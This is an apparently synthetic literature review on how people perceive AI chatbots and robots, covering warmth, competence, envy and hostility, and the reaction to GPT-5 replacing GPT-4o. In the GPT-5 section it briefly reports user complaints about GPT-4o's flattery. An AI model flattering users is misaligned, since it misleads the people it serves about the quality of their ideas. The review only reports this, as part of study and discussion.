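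The descriptions changed people's expectations before the chat, as intended. On five-point scales, people expected a usability of 3.10 after reading a competent-sounding description and 2.41 after an incompetent-sounding one. They expected a warmth of 3.53 after a warm description and 2.71 after a cold one. People who had read no description expected 2.99 for usability and 3.35 for warmth, so the unflattering descriptions lowered expectations much more than the flattering ones raised them.

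After the chat, the difference in warmth had almost disappeared (3.64 against 3.50, which is not statistically significant). The difference in usability had reversed:

| Description | Usability expected | Usability after use | Willingness to keep using it | Willingness to cooperate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent (professional, executive) | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.69 |
| Not competent (toddler, teenager) | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 | 4.39 |

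Usability is a proxy for competence here. Participants answered questions about whether the system was frustrating, easy to use and able to meet their requirements. They may therefore have found the "toddler" more pleasant to use without thinking it more intelligent.

Warm descriptions had smaller effects, all favorable. People who read one were more willing to cooperate with the chatbot (4.23 versus 3.85) and spent about four minutes longer with it, but they were not detectably more willing to keep using it.

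### Why a flattering description can backfire

Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. People expect a travel professional to be able to book a flight, but would be pleasantly surprised if a toddler could. The effect of warm descriptions on cooperation fits the opposite theory, assimilation, which holds that people tend to see what they expect to see.

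The researchers also conclude that users are less forgiving when a competent-sounding system makes mistakes, but their figures do not show this directly. Usability ratings rose during the chat in both groups, by about 0.5 points when the chatbot had been described as competent and 1.6 when it had been described as incompetent. So the chatbot exceeded the average participant's expectations in both groups, and the competent description did harm only by making the pleasant surprise smaller. The study did not include a chatbot that failed at its task. A modest description might help less with such a chatbot, because the failure would confirm what the user already expected.

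A second experiment compared five descriptions that all sounded warm but implied different levels of competence, with 20 people in each group. Willingness to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler scored significantly higher than these three, but the other descriptions, including a "middle schooler", did not differ significantly from one another. This pattern fits better with an extremely low expectation producing an unusually large surprise than with every small increase in promised ability reducing goodwill toward a product.

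However, a modest description can discourage people from trying a system. In a third experiment, 80 new participants each read one of the original four descriptions and rated how likely they were to try the system, without using it. The professional scored 3.35, the executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The toddler description, which did so well after use, would therefore have put most people off beforehand. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a company could attract users with a competent-sounding description and then lower their expectations early in the conversation, for example by having the chatbot admit that it is still learning.

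Khadpe and colleagues asked people to rate the public descriptions of five real chatbots: XiaoIce, Mitsuku, Tay, Replika and Woebot. All five descriptions implied high competence, somewhere between that of a recent graduate and a trained professional. The description of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that attracted so much trolling that the company withdrew it, also seemed very cold. The researchers see a pattern here, but five products that differ in many other ways cannot confirm it.

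The experiments date from 2020, when few people booked travel through a chatbot, and each conversation lasted no more than about 20 minutes. A one-line description probably has less influence on people who use a chatbot every day and have formed their own opinion of it.

### Apparent age, gender and voice

*Bits and Biases* (Macieira, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an older face would make a chatbot seem warmer but less competent, in line with the stereotype of elderly people. Participants saw a recording of a chatbot called Dave recommending a wireless mouse. The recordings differed only in whether Dave's picture was young or old.

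In the first experiment, which used illustrations and had 202 participants, the picture made no detectable difference. On a nine-point scale, the young Dave scored 5.94 for warmth and 6.57 for competence, and the old Dave scored 6.01 and 6.49. The second experiment used realistic photographs with another 202 people. The young Dave scored higher for warmth (6.20 against 5.63), the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Its competence score was also higher (6.68 against 6.27), but that difference was not statistically significant.

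Macieira and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures evoke stereotypes more strongly, and that the older man in the photograph did not look old enough to count as elderly. Participants guessed that he was about 45, compared with about 59 for the older man in the illustration. The second experiment therefore changed both the realism of the pictures and the apparent age, so it cannot show which mattered. It also used only one photograph for each age, and the younger man may have had a friendlier face. The competence gap was about 70% as large as the warmth gap and in the same direction, so the results do not show that photographs affect only warmth.

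The evidence on gender and voice shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found female-voiced agents friendlier but less intelligent than male-voiced ones, and disclosed more information to agents with a female persona. Other researchers report the same pattern for female personas in general. A lower intelligence rating does not always make an agent less useful. In the same review, students paid more attention and learned more when a teaching agent had a female persona. All of this research predates today's fluent voice assistants, which may give people more reason to judge a voice by what it says.

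### Wording and tone

Tone is the easiest of these choices to study, because researchers can instruct a language model to change its style. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, told Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and likewise for competence. They had 58 people, mostly of college age, talk to all nine combinations and rate each on seven-point scales. Going from the minimal to the maximal instruction changed the average ratings as follows:

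| Instruction changed | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | No detectable change |

Making the chatbot more competent also raised its warmth rating by almost a full point, while making it warmer raised its competence rating only slightly. A designer who wants to improve both impressions would therefore gain more from improving the answers than from adding friendly phrases.

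Most of the improvement came between the minimal and medium versions, with 1.75 of the 2.83 points for warmth and 2.47 of the 2.97 points for competence. The minimal versions were deliberately cold or inept, which few companies would want in a product, so the full range overstates what a redesign could achieve. Each participant also saw all nine versions, which made the differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses only one.

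Kadambi and colleagues assigned another 57 people to chatbots that showed different kinds of empathy. Instructing a chatbot to share the user's feelings raised its perceived warmth by 1.31 points and had no detectable effect on its perceived competence. Instructing it to understand the user's state of mind raised perceived competence by about 0.80 points and perceived warmth by 0.32.

The topic of conversation also matters. In the group with varying warmth and competence, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.37, compared with 3.80 among those who discussed biology or history. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the empathy group.

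In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made a more realistic comparison, with 199 people who each saw only one style. The neutral chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered factual questions plainly. For the warm version, the researchers had the model rewrite the same answers with emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer of further help. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. The difference is clear, but less than a third of the one in Kadambi and colleagues' most extreme comparison.

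The neutral chatbot also scored above the midpoint of the scale. So did GPT-5.4, a newer model, which scored 4.49 for warmth in its neutral style in *Personalized to Persuade*. People seem to find current chatbots fairly warm unless someone has made them cold, which leaves less room for compliments and emojis to add warmth. In that experiment, greetings, praise and emojis still made the assistant seem warmer, but did not detectably change trust in its competence. The researchers suspect that emojis can even make an assistant seem worse, and cite earlier work in which emoticons in formal messages made the sender seem less competent and no warmer.

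A friendlier tone can also improve people's experience without changing every rating of the system. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a city map with help from either a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot called NAVI. People who used the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation, by about 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct version. They did not rate the chatbot as significantly more helpful or the conversation as significantly more natural. The study did not measure warmth or competence.

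The friendly NAVI's higher success rate may be due to clearer directions rather than tone, because it also repeated instructions when a user seemed confused and occasionally mentioned nearby landmarks. Another 158 people, who followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links the use of "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as more threatening. Perceived threat can reflect a system's power as well as its intentions, so the finding does not show whether the pronoun affects perceived warmth, perceived competence or neither.

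### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI emphasized better programming and fewer false statements in its launch demonstrations, but many users mainly noticed that the new model treated them differently. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, although others had complained about its flattery that April. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

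The complaints were common, at least on Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classified the posts in the main ChatGPT forum from August 7 to August 14. Of these, 12.2% expressed frustration with a version of the product, 11.3% objected to the removal of GPT-4o or a loss of control, and 7.6% concerned missing conversations. Some posts fell into more than one category, and 1,332 posts (27.2%) fell into at least one. About 30% of those 1,332 also involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional use of ChatGPT. Emotional attachment therefore played a substantial part in the reaction, but most complaints did not clearly involve it.

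Individual comments show the same mixture of concerns about warmth and competence. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the old model "felt warmer—like a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who thought the new one struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

The episode is therefore a useful example of how much some users care about a chatbot's manner, but it is not a controlled test of warmth, because OpenAI changed the whole model and not only its tone. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reported complaints that GPT-5 gave shorter answers, worked more slowly and had tighter usage limits, even for paying customers. Any of these changes could make a service seem less generous. A short answer may also seem curt even if the model's style is otherwise unchanged.

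The way OpenAI made the switch is another possible cause. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Willison (2025) recorded a promise from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give plenty of notice before any future removal. Some of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that 15.3% were mainly about the company's response and whether users could trust it, while 14.9% were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o itself.

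The people who posted also chose to do so, and they were comparing GPT-5 with a model they had just lost. Someone who had never used GPT-4o might have found GPT-5 friendly. The warmth score for GPT-5.4 in a neutral style suggests this, although it comes from a later model and a different group of people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared several generations of GPT models because its researchers knew of no published study that had tested the users' claims. It did not find that the newer models had become less empathetic. If empathy did not decline, at least some users perceived a coldness that had another cause.

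To test the effect of tone alone, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two versions of the same model that differed only in tone, and have both groups rate warmth and competence. The GPT-5 launch did not allow this comparison because everyone who received the model received all the changes together.

### Personality settings

OpenAI responded by changing the default style and then letting users choose their own. Within a week of the launch, Altman said the company was working on a warmer personality, but one "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Mezha's *OpenAI will change the "personality" of GPT-5 after user criticism* (2025). An update soon made GPT-5 use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said it found no increase in flattery in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after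 user feedback* (2025). In November the company released GPT-5.1 and again described the default version as warmer.

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also added three preset personalities that users can select: Professional, Candid and Quirky. SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities* (2025) notes that the company renamed "Robot" to "Efficient" and "Listener" to "Friendly". The old names compared each preset to a machine or a person, much like the descriptions in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, while the new names describe how it behaves.

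The presets can differ considerably in tone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user worries because somebody read their message an hour ago and has not replied. The Efficient preset answers, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly preset agrees that the user is probably overthinking it, but adds that this is "not a moral failing". OpenAI says that choosing a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, but this claim is about a setting and does not settle whether training a model to be warmer affects its accuracy.

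On December 19, 2025, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis to ChatGPT, as reported in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set each one to more, less or default. The company's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026), says that less warmth should make the tone more neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness.

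The page's examples suggest that tone and content are hard to separate. When a user asks for job interview advice, the warmer answer encourages them and recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and showing curiosity about the team. The less warm answer also recommends practice and examples, but adds researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance. Someone who preferred one answer might be responding to the advice as much as to the tone.

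Researchers could run a controlled experiment much more easily with these settings than with the launch of GPT-5, because they could assign the settings at random while keeping the model the same. Records of which settings users choose would be less informative, since people who select Friendly probably differ from those who select Efficient in what they use ChatGPT for and how they already feel about it. People who choose a warmer setting also know why the replies have become friendlier, so they may enjoy them without taking them as a sign that the system means well.

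## Whether competent but cold AI arouses envy

According to the stereotype content model, people should envy an AI system that seems competent but cold. In the most direct test, a card game with two robots, people reported very little envy, and neither the robots' skill nor their manner detectably changed it. Other research shows that people trust an AI less after imagining that it has outperformed them, but it does not show that envy is the reason. People mostly envy others who resemble them, and they may not see a machine as similar enough to envy.

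### The prediction

Only a system that seems both competent and cold is predicted to arouse the mixture of respect and resentment that Cuddy and colleagues call envious prejudice. To confirm this, an experiment has to show that such a system arouses more envy than one with any other combination of warmth and competence. Evidence that people dislike cold machines, or that capable machines make them nervous, does not confirm the prediction.

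In the model, coldness also comes from competition, so an AI should arouse envy only if the observer loses something when it succeeds. A spreadsheet is good at arithmetic and has no friendly feelings, but it isn't anyone's rival, so the model doesn't predict envy of it.

### What envy requires

According to *Envy, Social Comparison, and Depression on Social Networking Sites*, envy between individuals follows an unflattering comparison with someone who has a quality or possession that the envious person lacks and feels unable to match. The comparison must concern something that matters to the envious person's self-image, and the other person must seem similar to them. A keen amateur runner may envy a faster member of the same club, but not a colleague who sings well, because singing isn't part of the runner's self-image. Nor would the runner envy a motorcycle for its speed, because a machine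 is too dissimilar.

The stereotype content model predicts that people envy high-status groups that compete with them. This prediction may not extend to AI, mainly because envy may also require similarity. Research on human groups could not show whether it does, because the members of every group are at least human. If status and competition are enough, people should envy an AI that outperforms them at their expense. If similarity is also necessary, the same AI might cause fear or anger but little envy, at least until it seems more like a person.

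Many psychologists also distinguish two kinds of envy. As *Validating the “Two Faces” of Envy* explains, people who feel benign envy try to become as good as the person they envy, so they work harder and study how that person succeeded. People who feel malicious envy want to bring the other person down. They belittle that person's advantages and enjoy their failures. A programmer who feels benign envy of a coding assistant might study its solutions, while one who feels malicious envy might collect examples of its mistakes.

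Not everyone accepts this division. *#Blessed* describes an older view in which envy is a single painful and hostile feeling that can have good or bad results. But it also reports weak correlations between measures of the two kinds, from −0.07 to 0.32, which is a good reason to measure them separately. Envious prejudice is closer to malicious envy because it includes resentment.

Malicious envy is more likely when the other person's advantage seems undeserved and the envious person feels unable to change the situation, according to *Envy and Environmental Decision Making*. Both conditions could easily apply to AI. A translator cannot learn to work as fast as a language model, and may think that the model's ability comes from text that translators wrote. People may rarely envy AI, but when they do, the envy could well be malicious.

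### A card game with two robots

Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2019), in *The Stereotype Content Model applied to Human-Robot interactions in groups*, had 54 people play a Portuguese card game called Sueca with robots. The researchers recruited the participants, mostly young adults, at a technical university. At each table, two people and two robotic heads played in teams of one person and one robot. After three games the players switched partners and played three more, so each person played both with and against each robot. An anonymous manuscript of the study, under the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

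The researchers varied warmth through the robots' remarks and competence through their choice of cards. The competent and incompetent robots used the same algorithm, which simulated how the game might continue after each possible card. The competent robot played the card with the best average result, and the incompetent robot played the one with the worst. In a test of 500 simulated games, the competent robot's team won 96.4%. The two robots at each table differed in warmth or competence, but not both.

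Participants noticed the differences. On seven-point scales, they rated the warm robots 5.86 for warmth and the cold ones 3.63, and they rated the competent robots 5.43 for competence and the incompetent ones 3.32. They also rated how well each of four words described their feelings about each robot:

| Feeling | Warm robots | Cold robots |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 4.42 | 3.09 |
| Pity | 3.18 | 2.29 |
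| Contempt | 2.61 | 3.22 |
| Envy | 1.99 | 2.03 |

Warmth affected every feeling except envy. Competence had no detectable overall effect on any of the four feelings. Envy scores were 1.95 for competent robots and 2.07 for incompetent ones. Participants envied opponents slightly more than partners (2.16 against 1.86), as the model would predict, but this difference was not statistically significant.

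If the averages give each combination equal weight, as is usual in this kind of analysis, they also show that participants envied the competent, cold robot about 0.08 points less than the incompetent, warm one. The average for competent robots and the average for warm robots both include the competent, warm robot, so they can differ only because of the other robot in each. The model predicts clearly more envy of the competent, cold robot.

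Some of the manuscript's statistics are inconsistent. The p-value for the comparison between partners and opponents is .093 in the text but .063 in the table. The table also lists identical figures for the effects of role and competence on envy, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The p-value for the effect of coldness on contempt is .042 in the text but below .001 in the table. None of these discrepancies makes the envy result significant. The published abstract reports that different levels of warmth and competence were associated with distinct emotional responses, which fits the results for the other three feelings but not for envy.

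### Why the robots aroused so little envy

Oliveira and colleagues suspect a floor effect, meaning that envy scores were too close to the bottom of the scale for differences between robots to show. This would explain why no robot scored much lower than another. But the model predicts that the competent, cold robot will raise envy, and the scale had plenty of room above 2 to record an increase. Either the robot did not arouse envy, or participants did not admit to it.

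People may be reluctant to admit envy, and they report little malicious envy even toward other people. In *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison*, social media users recalled comparing themselves with people superior to them. Their malicious envy averaged only 2.25 on a six-point scale, while their benign envy averaged 3.59. A score near 2 out of 7 for robots therefore does not show that they arouse less envy than people do. Asking about envy of a human player would have helped, but participants rated only the robots.

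The study measured envy with a single word, so it could not distinguish benign from malicious envy or check whether participants all understood the word the same way. The small sample was a less serious problem for the overall comparisons. Judging by the figures for partners and opponents, a difference of about a third of a point would have been statistically significant. The study could have missed a smaller effect, or one limited to a particular combination of warmth, competence and role.

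The game may also have mattered too little to participants to arouse envy. They received a movie voucher for taking part, whether they won or lost, and few of them are likely to have based their self-image on being good at Sueca. The cold robots scored only slightly below the middle of the warmth scale, so they may have seemed unfriendly but not hostile. The experiment is good evidence that an unfriendly robot doesn't arouse envy just by playing cards well, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that competes with people for something they value.

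Participants were most willing to play again with the warm, competent robot (5.82), followed by the warm, incompetent one (4.51), the cold, competent one (3.50) and the cold, incompetent one (2.12). They were therefore more willing to cooperate with a cold robot if it was good at the game, as the model predicts for envied groups, but they did not report envy. People may simply tolerate an unpleasant partner who helps them win.

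*Helping Not Hurting* (Mieczkowski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied both the stereotype content model and the BIAS map to social robots. The BIAS map concerns behavior, which the card game covered only in its question about playing again. The map predicts active harm from both envy and contempt, so an attack on a robot would not show which of the two the attacker felt. The predictions differ only in passive behavior, so a person who damages a delivery robot and never uses the service fits the prediction for contempt better than the one for envy.

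### Losing to an AI at poker

Comparing themselves with an AI can lower people's trust in it. Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People’s Willingness to Collaborate*, asked 797 people to imagine they had just finished a poker tournament. Participants read that a person or an AI had done either better than they had or about as well. They then rated how willing they would be to work with that person or AI on an unrelated task.

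People were less willing to work with an AI that had outperformed them than with one that had equaled them. They also had less trust in its goodwill, its integrity and even its competence. Their lower trust in its competence is odd, because all they had learned about the superior AI was that it played better.

Envy is one possible explanation for people's lower willingness to work with the AI, but it is an interpretation of the results rather than something the experiment found. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article by one of the researchers for the German internet research institute HIIG, suggests that people who feel inferior often experience envy, self-doubt or a threat to their self-esteem, and that these feelings then affect how they judge the AI. The researchers tested trust as an explanation. Asbach's dissertation, *Do I want to work with this AI?* (2024), reports that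 lower trust in the AI's benevolence, integrity and competence helped explain the lower willingness to work with it. The dissertation also cites earlier research on people for the idea that losers may resent those who beat them.

The drop in perceived competence is the best evidence of envy, because belittling a rival's ability is typical of malicious envy. But participants may have thought that a program good enough to beat them at poker would be too specialized for other work. Poker also rewards bluffing, so a strong player might seem less honest for reasons unrelated to envy. And because nobody read about an AI that had done worse, the difference could partly come from extra trust in an AI that seemed to match their own level.

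Participants also preferred working with an AI to working with a person, whether or not the other party had outperformed them. If losing to a machine caused as much resentment as losing to a person, this preference would need another explanation, such as a belief that AI is more useful. Asbach suggests that paying people for good results on the second task might reverse the negative effect, because they would then care more about the AI's help than about having lost to it. Such a reversal would fit the BIAS map's prediction of cooperation with a useful rival, but it would also fit self-interest.

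### Comparing creative work

Envy requires people to think that somebody else is better at something, and they do not always think that about AI. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran 11 experiments with 6,801 participants in total. In the main experiments, everyone in a comparison saw the same piece of work, but some read that an AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. They then rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that they could do better:

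| Work shown | Credited to an AI | Credited to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 |

People were more confident in their own creative ability when they thought a creative work came from an AI rather than a person. Even with a poem by Robert Frost, participants were more confident that they could write a better one if they thought an AI had written it. Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability against other people's. Participants thought the AI was less creative than another person, so it gave them a lower standard to meet.

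The extra confidence affected behavior in one experiment. Of the people who thought an AI had written the story, 23.5% were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. In the cartoon experiment, people who had seen the supposedly AI-written caption thought their own captions were funnier, but independent judges found no difference between the groups.

These results make envy of AI less likely in creative work, but they compare AI with other people. Most of the scores are below the middle of the scale, so the average participant did not feel clearly superior to the AI. For the factual paragraph, participants doubted they could do better than either author. People can therefore compare themselves unfavorably with AI, although in this case the comparison was no more unflattering than one with a person.

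The quality of the work also mattered more than its supposed source. In another experiment, Reich and Teeny showed people either a good or a bad cartoon caption. The good caption lowered their confidence by 1.40 points, while crediting a caption to an AI raised it by 0.42. People may therefore stop treating AI as a low standard once they see enough excellent work from it. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

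In two further experiments, participants who read that an AI had more emotional depth or authenticity became less confident in their own ability, just as they did when they read the same about a person. So beliefs about AI's creativity can change. None of the experiments measured envy, and the participants were ordinary survey respondents, who have far less reason than a professional illustrator to take the comparison personally.

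### Losing a job to a robot

Work matters to most people's self-image, so losing a job to somebody more capable would probably cause envy. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that being replaced by robots threatened people's self-image less than being replaced by other people. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that in that paper's first studies, 67% of participants preferred human replacements when they imagined a company replacing other people, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own job.

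Participants who imagined losing their own job also expected to feel less sad, angry or frustrated if a robot replaced them than if a person did. Recently unemployed people showed the same pattern. According to TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), the university's account of all 11 studies, people compare themselves less with machines, so being replaced by one threatens their self-worth less. In a survey of 296 manufacturing workers described by Big Think, the third who expected technology to replace them soon still preferred that to being replaced by other people.

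The same participants thought robots were a greater threat to their economic future. According to Rotterdam School of Management, this is because people realize that a robot's advantage may be permanent and that their own skills may be obsolete. So a person can fear that a machine will threaten their livelihood without feeling personally inferior to it. This fear is different from envy, although both could produce hostility toward the same machine.

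People may be able to compare themselves with a machine but do it less readily than with a colleague. This could explain why Granulo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Reich and Teeny's, which show that people compare themselves with AI. Reich and Teeny asked participants whether they could do better than the author, while someone who imagines losing a job can choose whether to make the comparison.

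The technology has also changed since 2019, when participants who imagined a robot worker may have pictured a mechanical arm on an assembly line. A system that writes emails, gives advice and talks about its work has more in common with an office worker. If people don't envy machines because machines are too unlike them, a more human-like persona could make envy more likely, even if it also makes the system seem warmer. Researchers could test this by giving one capable AI several personas that differ only in how human they seem.

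### Envy of the people behind the AI

People who use AI, own it or profit from it are more obvious targets for envy than the software itself, because they can enjoy money and status and others can compare themselves with them. In the surveys behind the stereotype content model, Americans placed rich people among the competent but cold groups that society envies. The owner of a successful AI company would fit this stereotype well, especially to someone who thinks the company took their work or their customers.

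Some of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected are complaints of this kind, such as the one about companies that already make too much money. But a complaint about unfair profits need not come from envy. A writer who objects to a company training its model on her books may want payment or a say in the matter without wishing to own an AI company. She would then feel moral indignation at how the company gained its advantage rather than envy of the advantage itself, although the two often occur together.

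Workers are closer and more similar to a colleague who uses AI than to a billionaire. *The double-edged sword effect of social comparison orientation on college students’ creativity* lists perceived similarity, feelings of injustice and whether people credit an advantage to luck or effort as established influences on envy. These influences could have opposing effects here. An advantage that comes from a tool is weaker evidence of the colleague's talent, so it may be less painful, but it may also seem less deserved.

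In Granulo and colleagues' research, participants felt less threatened by human replacements who relied on technology such as AI than by those who did not. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that others often judge people more harshly for relying on AI at work, a reaction that seems closer to looking down on a colleague than to envy.

Asbach also studied rivalry with people who have AI help. In an auction experiment, 613 participants bid against a human opponent who had no help, help from another person or help from one of two kinds of AI. He measured how far they bid past a limit set in advance, which shows a desire to win at any cost. Participants overbid most against an opponent without help, and it made no difference whether the help came from a person or an AI. AI help therefore did not intensify the rivalry, although overbidding is not a measure of envy.

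Comparisons between people may still matter in workplaces that use AI. WorkAI, a Finnish research project that began with 2,109 employees in autumn 2024 and followed them for a year, found that those who were more inclined to compare themselves with others were more exhausted. Frequent use of AI alone did not appear to increase exhaustion. The study did not measure envy either. None of this research compares envy of an AI with envy of its users and owners.

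### Separating envy from fear and contempt

A better test would have people compete with an AI at something they care about. Researchers could recruit professional translators to compete for money against an AI whose translations were clearly better or worse than theirs. They could randomize whether the AI's winnings came out of the translator's pay or a separate fund. According to the model, envy should be greatest when the AI is better and its winnings come out of the translator's pay.

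Half the participants should believe that the opponent is a person. This would show whether the contest can arouse envy at all, which the card game could not show. If people envied the human opponent but not the AI, even though both had produced the same translations, the researchers could conclude that being a machine made the difference. If they envied neither, the contest or the questions would be at fault.

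The questionnaire would need several items each for benign envy, malicious envy, fear, contempt and anger. Fear is particularly important to measure, since Rennes School of Business' *AI at work* describes it as central to employees' reactions in two experiments with AI-powered "virtual colleagues". Because people may not admit to envy, the researchers could also let participants spend some of their own money on actions that fit one feeling better than the others:

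| Feeling | What should increase it | Action that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious envy | The opponent is better at something the participant values | Paying to reduce the opponent's winnings after the contest is over |
| Fear | The opponent could take the participant's work in future | Paying to keep the opponent out of future contests |
| Contempt | The opponent seems both incompetent and ill-intentioned | Paying to avoid working with the opponent, even when it poses no threat |

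Researchers could also tell some participants that the opponent would never compete or work again. This should reduce their fear, but any envy should remain because they would still have lost to the opponent.

Participants' ratings of the opponent's work could also help measure envy. In three studies with 1,374 people, *Blinded by envy, protected by identification* found that people who felt benign envy rated an envied person's ideas as more creative than people who felt malicious envy did. Translators who felt malicious envy might therefore mark an opponent's work lower than independent judges would. People may mark down AI work whether or not they envy it, so the researchers should compare the marks for an AI that won at the translator's expense with those for an equally good AI that won from the separate fund.

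The experiment would have to be much larger than the card game. Reich and Teeny calculated that 200 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two groups. Testing whether skill and competition together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects usually takes more people.

The researchers would also have to decide who receives the AI's winnings, since software cannot spend them. They could tell one group of participants that the money goes to the company that owns the AI, and another that the AI wins only points with no cash value. If the first group paid to reduce the winnings and the second did not, this would show resentment of the company rather than the AI.

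## Other sources of hostility toward AI

People can be hostile to AI without envying it. In experiments, they react badly to machines that might take their jobs, disobey them or blur the line between people and machines. They often direct the resulting hostility at someone else, such as a coworker or an employer. Researchers know less about why people insult chatbots or damage robots, and the evidence rarely shows whether the machine's competence or coldness contributed.

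### Kinds of hostility and their targets

Hostility can take at least five forms, and a person can show one without the others. A nurse may hate an AI scheduling system but follow its schedule, while a programmer who enjoys using a coding assistant may want the government to restrict the company that made it. Most forms also have several possible targets, and some have explanations that involve no ill will toward the machine:

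| Form | Possible targets | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile feeling | The system, its maker, or people who profit from it | General anxiety about the future |
| Support for restrictions | Mainly makers and users, since laws bind people and companies | Caution about a technology the person likes |
| Refusal to cooperate | The system, or the employer who introduced it | The system isn't useful |
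| Verbal abuse | The system, or the company that might read the message | Frustration, or curiosity about the reply |
| Physical damage | The machine, its owner, or a third party such as the government | The machine is an easy thing to break |

### Realistic and identity threat

Psychologists who study prejudice distinguish two threats that people may see in another group. Gray, Yam and colleagues apply this distinction to machines in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. A realistic threat endangers people's jobs, resources or safety, as when a warehouse worker expects a robot to replace her. An identity threat, which the paper calls symbolic threat, endangers the values or qualities that make a group distinctive, as when a chess fan with no money at stake is dismayed that a computer beat the world champion.

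A machine can pose a realistic threat without being better than people. A self-service checkout can threaten a cashier's job even if it is slower, because it is cheaper.

Realistic threat explains some differences in who worries about automation. Gray and colleagues review research which found that older people, people on low incomes and members of racial minorities are more likely to think that automation threatens their jobs. Senior managers are more enthusiastic about machines than frontline employees are. People also object less to robots in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. These findings are consistent with worry about losing work, although the groups differ in other ways too.

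People feel less personally diminished when a robot takes their job than when another person does. This finding can coexist with identity threat, because someone may not measure their own worth against a robot's and still dislike the idea that machines can do what once seemed uniquely human.

### Robots that look human and outperform people

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a robot's appearance and ability make it threatening. The researchers showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that looks like its engineer. The other was NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots gave the same answers in the same voice.

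Some participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. Others heard only that the robots could do these things. Participants then rated the threat from robots in general on seven-point scales, and their support for robotics research on a ten-point scale:

| Robot in the video | What participants heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
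|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO | Outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Participants who saw the android described as outperforming people reported more realistic threat and more threat to their identity than those who saw the android without that claim or those who saw NAO, a less human-like robot, described as having the same abilities. They were also less willing to support research, though the difference from the group that saw the superior NAO was only borderline significant. The claim of superior ability had no detectable effect when the robot was the machine-like NAO.

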